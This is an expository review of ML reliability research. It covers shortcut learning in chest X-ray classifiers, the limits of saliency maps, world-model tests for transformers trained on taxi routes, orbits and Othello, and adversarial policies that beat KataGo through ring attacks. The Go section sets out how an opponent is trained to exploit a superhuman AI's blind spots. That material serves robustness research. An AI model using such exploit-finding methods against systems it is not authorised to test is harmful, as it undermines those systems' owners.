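In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two standard kinds of network on NIH images and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On a slightly different list of findings, its average AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas a program had extracted the NIH labels from written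 reports.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital needs a cut-off above which the model flags a patient. The cut-offs chosen at NIH transferred badly. The same network flagged 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) at NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although it still ranked those patients well. Resetting the cut-off with local data should fix much of this without any explanation of the network. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a system for hospitals in Thailand, similarly reports that adapting a model to local data closed much of the gap in an earlier Thai study.

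Shortcuts are harder to assess in current models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a network that had learned from X-rays and medical text together. They cite an older network for detecting collapsed lungs that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A classifier they trained on MedCLIP's internal activity scored 0.840 and 0.812, a far smaller gap. They still see signs of a shortcut, because the classifier's confidence diverged between images with and without drains in the later layers. Other researchers had found that localised shortcuts emerge in those layers.

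That evidence is fairly weak, partly because of the data. A program had labelled the drains for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected. They also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found differences in sharpness and contrast that revealed the diagnosis in a COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

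### Equal scores and different failures

So far, each network has used a cue because the data rewarded it. Sometimes the data leave the choice open. Imagine a training set in which a sign in the lung (x₁) and a mark on the film (x₂) are always both present or both absent, and a model that outputs

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Any weights that add up to 1 give identical outputs on this data, so they all get the same score. For a patient with the sign but no mark, the output is w₁, which could be 1, 0 or any other number. Its value may depend on the random numbers used to start the training.

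Training can return many solutions that score equally on the tests but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. To detect it, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and compared the copies on *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

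The effect is clearest in ordinary photographs. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated one.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two copies estimated probabilities about equally accurately on all four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the new one. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some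 skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

Retraining with a new seed would not have removed the asthma rule, because the rule improved the score and any accurate model would tend to learn it. With underspecification, some of the equally good copies may not have the fault, and a stress test can help find them. An explanation or a hospital's validation of one copy may not apply to another, which matters when researchers publish instructions for making a model instead of the model itself. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that one set of instructions could produce a range of models.

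### What heat maps can and cannot show

People most often try to explain an image network with a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to each pixel's brightness. DeGrave and colleagues used a more elaborate kind, which highlighted the lungs in some images and left-right markers, arrows or image edges in others.

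A heat map can look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and drawing the map again. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't show what the network learned in training. A second test compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed included two popular ones, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

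However, a method's failure on the weight test may be due as much to the images used as to the method itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the right object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

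A map that passes the test may still not be useful to a doctor. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights. But on a set of Stanford images, the map's brightest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for only 58% of findings with one network and 38% with the other. When radiologists marked a single point themselves, they hit the area 89% of the time.

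Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether the network was more likely to be right when its map was concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with maps most concentrated on the chest reduced this to 50%, but keeping the half with scores furthest above the cut-off reduced it to 42%. At NIH, selecting by the map was slightly worse than keeping every flag. Adding the map to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the first network's detector worse.

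Part of the reason is mathematical. In many image networks, the last step averages a grid of local values Mᵢⱼ over N positions to get the score:

score = b + (1/N) Σ Mᵢⱼ

One common type of heat map displays this grid as a picture. It shows how the score is spread over the image, but it can't be used to check the score independently because it consists of the same numbers. A map also shows where a cue is without identifying it. A network could identify the hospital from many regions of the NIH images, so one that relied on that cue could still produce a map centred on the lungs.

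Heat maps are more useful for suggesting possible cues that researchers then test. DeGrave and colleagues used them to identify the markers and shoulders, then confirmed by editing the images that these affected the model's predictions.

### Whether validation is enough

If explanations are this unreliable, perhaps medicine should not insist on them. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Careful trials justify using such drugs, whereas plausible theories of disease have often led doctors to useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that doctors should demand good evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use, and should not give up accuracy for an explanation.

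In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people are justified in trusting an algorithm if it reliably produces correct results. Evidence of reliability, they say, can come from validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures. They add that a reliable output doesn't by itself determine what a doctor should do.

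The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched it everywhere would be the model itself. She concludes that developers should build models that people can read from the start. She thinks such models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, as in the pneumonia records. When many different models score about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. D'Amour and colleagues see a danger in having so many models that score equally well.

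The asthma rule passed validation, which makes it an awkward case for anyone relying on validation. A defender can answer that the researchers validated the wrong thing, and that the model needed a randomized trial, like those used for drugs, in which some hospitals follow its advice. Such a trial would measure the effect of sending patients home, so it could detect the harm, but only by letting asthma patients come to harm. Since few patients in the trial would have asthma, their deaths might not stand out in the average. Because the rule was readable, the researchers could see the danger before any patient was exposed to it.

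The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because a network may behave differently with a new scanner or after retraining, whereas aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. Results from one trial therefore generalize less well for a network than for a drug, unless the hospital keeps the same version and monitors its results.

Rudin's position has difficulties too. In the 1990s, choosing the readable model could mean accepting worse predictions. On the dataset where the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, logistic regression ranked a survivor as higher risk than a patient who died in 23% of pairs, compared with 14% for the networks. Better readable models have since closed such gaps on some tables of patient data, but images are harder because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin's group has developed a readable network for breast X-rays that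 bases its predictions on features radiologists use. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested this network and several opaque models on data from outside the original site. All of them did worse than before, including the readable one, and the AUC for predicting cancer fell by 0.12 on average.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such systems should not be used on patients until they have been explained, because outside testing can miss a shortcut. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor a network's confidence rather than its heat maps. These recommendations are compatible, since the first concerns investigating a system before use and the second concerns warning about a single patient. Both groups could accept D'Amour and colleagues' proposal that developers write down how a model must behave, for instance that its diagnosis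 must not depend on the camera, and test that directly. This is still validation, but developers can only write such a test if someone already suspects that the camera matters.

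## Route and orbit predictors that did not learn the map or the law

Nobody has a complete account of how an X-ray should lead to a diagnosis, but a street map determines which turns are legal, and Newton's laws determine where a planet goes next. Researchers can therefore compare what a network has learned about routes or orbits with the right answer. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa, in 2024 and 2025, concluded that networks with nearly perfect predictions had learned neither the map nor the law. Later work disputes part of this conclusion, and in 2026 one group found an accurate map inside the best of the route networks.

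### Taxi rides as lists of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next item in the list without giving them the map.

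One set of routes followed the shortest paths, another followed the shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third consisted of random walks. In all three cases, the next turn the network rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of complete routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

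The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths, random detours | Random walks, random detours | Shortest paths, lowest-ranked turns | Random walks, lowest-ranked turns |
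|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 99 | 66 | 100 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 | 0 | 93 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 | 0 | 51 |

The shortest-path routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of such rides (0.99³⁸) will have none. That is close to the 69% that were valid, so a single detour was probably enough to make a ride invalid in most cases.

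Unlike shortest paths, random walks contain wrong turns and the moves that follow them. The random-walk network also had more weights and far more training routes (91 million against 2.9 million), but size is probably not the main reason for its advantage, because an equally large network trained on 31 million of the "traffic" routes handled detours no better than the shortest-path network.

### Two tests on a four-junction map

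Checking one turn at a time can miss a serious misunderstanding of the map. Imagine a town with four junctions and three two-way streets:

```
A     B
|     |
C --- D
```

A model could turn south first from A or B and north first from C or D, then always go back the way it came. Every turn would be legal, so the model would score 100% on next turns even though it contains almost nothing of the map.

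Vafa and colleagues defined two tests that catch such a model. The *compression* test checks whether the model treats two routes to the same state alike. One ride starts at A and goes south, then east. Another starts at B and goes south. Both reach D, where north and west are legal. The model fails the test because it allows only west after the first ride and only north after the second.

The *distinction* test measures whether the model tells different states apart. Rides at A and B can both only go south, so no single turn separates them, but "south, then east" does because it is legal from A but not from B. Recall is the share of separating continuations that the model allows from one state and rejects from the other. The model only ever goes back and forth, so it allows neither this continuation nor longer ones such as "south, north, south, east", and its recall is 0. Precision is the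 share of the continuations the model treats as separating that actually separate the states.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that for any two different states, some continuation is possible from one but not the other, though it may be long. A perfect next-turn predictor must therefore have the whole map right, but a nearly perfect one may still have much of it wrong.

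| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, it samples 30 likely continuations of the first route from the network. The pair fails if any of them contains a turn that the network gives less than a 1% chance after the second route. If 2.3% of continuations failed, spread evenly over the pairs, only about half the pairs would pass (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5). The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore come from fairly rare errors.

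The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and used real streets as long as a route was valid. At the first impossible turn, it added the false street that allowed the largest number of the following turns. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that leave an intersection facing east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether random errors could explain these streets, the researchers added such errors to real routes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

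### From orbits to forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler did, has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

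They then gave the network a little further training (*fine-tuning*) to output the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The forces it predicted for our own solar system were poor, even though it had seen the true force at 1% of the points. The researchers next fine-tuned it on thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

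That comparison somewhat favours the simple method, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and the network therefore can't infer it from the positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network's formula was still wrong.

Force is only one quantity, so they built a more general test, the *inductive-bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when examples are few. On the four-junction map, the probe would work like this:

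1. Give each junction a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a few routes, each with the label of the junction where it ends.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other routes.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, many times.

If the network generalises by junction, all routes to D will get the same prediction in each round, whereas routes to A and B will agree only about half the time. The two scores are

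respects state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

rescaled so that 1 is perfect. For orbits, the labels were random weighted sums of masses, relative positions and velocities, and the researchers compared 100 fine-tuned copies with a method that used those quantities directly. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

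### From accurate prediction to a correct internal model

The hope that prediction leads to understanding rests on an inference with four steps:

1. The network predicts sequences accurately.
2. The sequences come from a process with a hidden state, such as a position on a map.
3. Predicting them so accurately requires keeping track of that state.
4. So the network keeps track of the state, and will use it in related tasks.

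The third step fails whenever an easier rule predicts well enough, as turning back does in the four-junction town. This is a form of underspecification, since the data do not force the network to learn the map. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also cites a theoretical limit: no method is guaranteed to learn exactly which sequences are legal from legal examples alone, although learning to produce only legal ones may be possible.

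The fourth step can fail even if the third holds, because a network may track the state correctly in familiar cases and lose it in others. For the same reason, we can't infer from a network's bad errors that it lacks a good map.

### Game boards that researchers can read and edit

The strongest evidence that prediction can produce an internal model comes from Othello, a game in which placing a disc flips any opposing discs caught between it and another disc of the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised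 games can't explain the result.

They trained a small classifier to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and at the best layer it was wrong for 1.7% of squares. They then altered the activity until the classifier's output showed one disc in the other colour. After this change, the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. This worked even for boards that cannot occur in a legal game.

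*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the classifier was so complex that it might have been computing the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely answered this objection. A simple weighted sum of the model's activity classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, provided the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activity at each layer is enough to flip a disc.

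The taxi study's tests support the same conclusion about this network, which scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when a random move replaced its choice 10% of the time. As with the taxis, training on wide-ranging random data worked better than training on expert choices, although here the random set was also far larger.

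A transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello scored lower on the inductive-bias probe than an untrained one. It scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the untrained network. The trained network tended to merge different boards that had the same legal moves, and its training required it to get only the legal moves right. Yet when both networks were trained to predict which player had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. It had evidently learned something useful about the board from its Othello training, so a low score on the probe does not show that a network has learned nothing about the state.

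### An accurate map in the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk taxi network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

To test whether the network used the patterns, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new intersection. Adding the pattern for a random intersection produced that turn in only 8% of trials. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

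The routes implied an impossible map because the network can confuse one intersection with another. More than 4,500 intersection patterns share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

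The signal is weakest when a ride has already lasted at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the map-drawing test, where a typical ride began 32 turns from its destination instead of 9. This partly describes where the model fails in terms an engineer could use, though the researchers worked it out after the failures were known.

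They tested this explanation by strengthening the correct signal after every turn. The share of map-drawing rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detoured rides still failed, so the weak signal is not the only problem.

They also found that compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17 when they moved the destination farther away, although the network's activity placed both routes at the right intersection in 99.8% of cases. The low score therefore reflected problems later in the ride, not a failure to identify where the two routes had met. This undermines the original interpretation of the compression test for this network, but the original conclusion still holds for the networks trained on shortest paths, since only 13 to 17% of intersections could be identified as reliably.

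Other teams have changed the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, which raised compression on the random walks from 0.65 to 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trains networks to predict several turns at once. This also improved compression but slightly lowered distinction precision, which a further addition to the method restored.

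### Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal codes. Force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented so imprecisely.

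Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it could use. Two are enough in principle, because for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. A network limited to two positions has to work out something equivalent to a. Its internal activity did contain the force almost exactly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the dimensions of the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9). With 100 past positions the pattern reversed, giving 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force.

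The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. The network with the longer history should fail when the past positions don't lie on one ellipse, for example after a spacecraft fires its engine, whereas a network that relies on the latest two positions should recover quickly. Liu and colleagues expect such a difference but did not test it. They also kept the sun's mass fixed. They read the force from the network's activity but did not edit that activity or repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is not known whether their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

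### Whether local rules are enough

A network may have a readable internal board but not calculate it by anything like the rules of the game. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so, as Nanda and colleagues note, it can't update the board one move at a time. Researchers who traced the calculation in 2024 found many narrow rules that work in parallel. One rule counts B4, C4 and D4 as a player's when that player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, though later layers tend to correct the errors. Late in the game, the network often settles on the legal moves before its internal board is complete, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then.

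Vafa and colleagues cite such findings to support their view that these networks rely on piecemeal rules instead of a coherent model. But Othello-GPT passes the state tests, and its moves change to match when its internal board is edited, so a collection of local rules can work very well for the task the network was trained on. Such a collection is hard to describe briefly, however. The rules of Othello are enough to determine which moves are legal on any board, but to predict Othello-GPT's errors, someone would have to work out how hundreds of local rules combine in each position. The researchers who found these local rules suggested that the network's rare illegal moves come from unusual positions that the rules handle badly, but they had not yet checked.

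## A superhuman Go program and the positions it misjudges

Local rules can produce almost perfect play and still fail badly on unusual positions, which are hard to find. Researchers trained a second program to find such positions for KataGo, David Wu's program for the board game Go and the strongest available to the public. They found that KataGo often loses when its stones form a large ring. Wu proposed a mechanism to explain this, but later experiments contradicted part of it.

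### How Go and KataGo work

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that all the stones in a chain share its liberties, and that a chain with none left comes off the board. Each move fills at most one liberty, so capturing a chain with three liberties takes at least three moves. When each player is trying to capture the other's chain, the player whose chain has more liberties usually succeeds first.

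In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains how KataGo works. A neural network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then tries out moves and replies, using the network to rate the resulting positions. The network plays better with the search than alone, so KataGo plays against itself with the search on, and the network is trained to predict the search's choices and the winner. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

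### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights directly. A random player would lose every game to a strong program, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved to later versions and finally to versions with more search.

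The first successful opponent exploited the end of the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, play stops when both sides pass, and a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The opponent left a few stones in KataGo's area. When KataGo passed too early, the opponent also passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

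They repeated the training against this repaired version and got an opponent with a different method. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new opponent first forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds. It then surrounds this ring of KataGo's stones from the outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

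More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but not enough to be a practical defence. The opponent won all 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

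Human amateurs easily beat this opponent, so it was not a better Go player than KataGo, even though training it took about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its method by studying its games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

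Game theorists have a measure for this kind of weakness. The *exploitability* of a strategy π is

max u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against π, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the result σ's side would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent that someone trains gives a lower bound on it. Unlike a run of clean tests, a trained opponent therefore shows how badly a program can do in the worst cases. The method also requires no explanation of the program. It returns lost games, and in this case people could summarise them in a sentence.

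### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning most of its layers update each point on the board using only the values there and at its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves about one point per layer. In an online discussion in 2023, Wu suggested how such a network might count the liberties of a long chain. Each stone would pass a running total to the next stone in each direction. A stone that received a count of 3 from the east and had one liberty of its own would pass on 4 to the west.

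Eight black stones, labelled A to H, form a ring. The letter O marks white stones, and dots mark the ring's three outside liberties.

```
  O . O
O A B C O
O H + D .
O G F E O
  O . O
```

(The middle point is a liberty too. It is left out of the count because four stones touch it, so a simple sum would count it more than once even without a ring.)

Replacing H with a white stone cuts the ring. The other seven stones now form a bent line from A to G, with the same three liberties, at B, D and F. After two steps, D has received a count of 1 from C's side, for B's liberty, and 1 from E's side, for F's. Adding D's own liberty gives the correct total of 3. The total stays at 3 in all later steps because nothing more arrives from the ends of the line.

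With H back in place, the stones form a closed ring, so the counts can keep going around it. The liberties of B and F each reach D after two steps by the short way and again after six by the long way. After eight steps, D's own liberty comes back to it from both sides.

| Steps | Count at D, ring cut | Count at D, ring complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 | 13 |

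In general, if the ring has L liberties and a stone has l of its own, the stone's count after k full laps is

l + 2kL

A player who believed this ring had seven liberties would expect to have at least seven moves to save it, but White needs only three to fill the outside. Such a miscount would fit with KataGo staying confident until just before the capture. To count a ring correctly, the network would have to track where each part of the total came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity.

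KataGo probably has no trouble with a ring this small. Such rings are extremely common in Go, and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and said that one in a professional game makes news among Go commentators. A count that fails only on large rings would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time, so training would do little to replace it.

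### Evidence from edited positions

Wu's main evidence came from changing positions and checking how KataGo evaluated the results. In many positions that KataGo had misjudged, the error disappeared when Wu broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner group. One commentator had doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported the theory, since KataGo fails on such problems consistently only when a large ring is present.

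These edits come close to Woodward's interventions, and they are good evidence that the ring is what matters. They don't show that the network counts liberties twice, because any mechanism that works on branching groups and fails on rings would give the same results. Wu thought the general idea was a little over 70% likely to be right, though the details might be wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly at layer 26 in a few channels (a channel is a set of values, one for each point on the board). A version of KataGo with extra training on ring positions differed from the original in much the same channels. This narrows down where to look for the mechanism, but it doesn't establish what those channels compute. Finding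 a liberty count there that grew with each trip round the ring would be much stronger support for Wu's account.

Wu had added components to KataGo that gather information from the whole board within a single layer, so the network does not depend entirely on passing values between neighbouring points. But a summary of the whole board need not record which stones are connected, so the network could still be relying on neighbouring points for that.

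### Three attempts at a repair

If KataGo failed on rings only because it had rarely seen them, showing it more should help. Since December 2022, Wu has started some of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions in which a ring attack is under way. The resulting networks learned to beat the original opponent, which won none of 50 games against one of them playing at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new networks, and it began to win again.

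Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this work in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by testing two other defences. The first was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest opponent, playing 18% of its games against that opponent and the rest against itself. The opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, in which a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board.

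The table shows how often newly trained opponents, all using ring attacks, beat each defended program. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the next two draw on *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Opponent | Defender's visits | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, May 2023 | Retrained original | 100,000 | 17.5% |
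| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% |

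The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained opponent in the nine-round test won most of its games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096. The original opponent had beaten the undefended KataGo at both settings. But the separately trained opponent needed less than 5% as much computing as the program it was attacking.

Over the nine rounds, KataGo apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common. After training, it could usually beat all the earlier opponents, provided it had some search. Each new opponent still attacked a ring, but one that differed in its size, its location or the group inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against.

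Wu's explanation, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the study, is that ring positions vary widely and come up too rarely in KataGo's practice games for it to learn them well. The ring may be large or small, its eye (an enclosed empty space) may be big, small or missing, the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing against another group outside. These features combine into a huge number of cases. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but they come up often enough for KataGo to learn them fairly well. Wu suspects that each opponent finds one or two weak cases, more or less at random, and stops exploring once it is winning. If so, training opponents one at a time will keep turning up failures without showing how many remain.

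### What the transformer result refutes

Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer on games it played against itself, so it could not have learned the weakness from a convolutional program's games. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to the retrained opponent. It also lost 2.5% to the original opponent, which had never trained against it and which amateurs can beat. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

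This shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. It also undermines the part of Wu's account that attributes the weakness to information having to travel from neighbour to neighbour, because a transformer doesn't have that restriction. Wu had said in 2023 that a transformer might or might not do better.

This result does not refute the rest of the explanation. KataGo's convolutional network might still count liberties twice, and the transformer might have learned a similar count or some other shortcut that fails on the same shapes. Wu's evidence that rings trigger the error does not depend on the type of network. The result is also consistent with rings being rare in training, since both kinds of network learned from self-play. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

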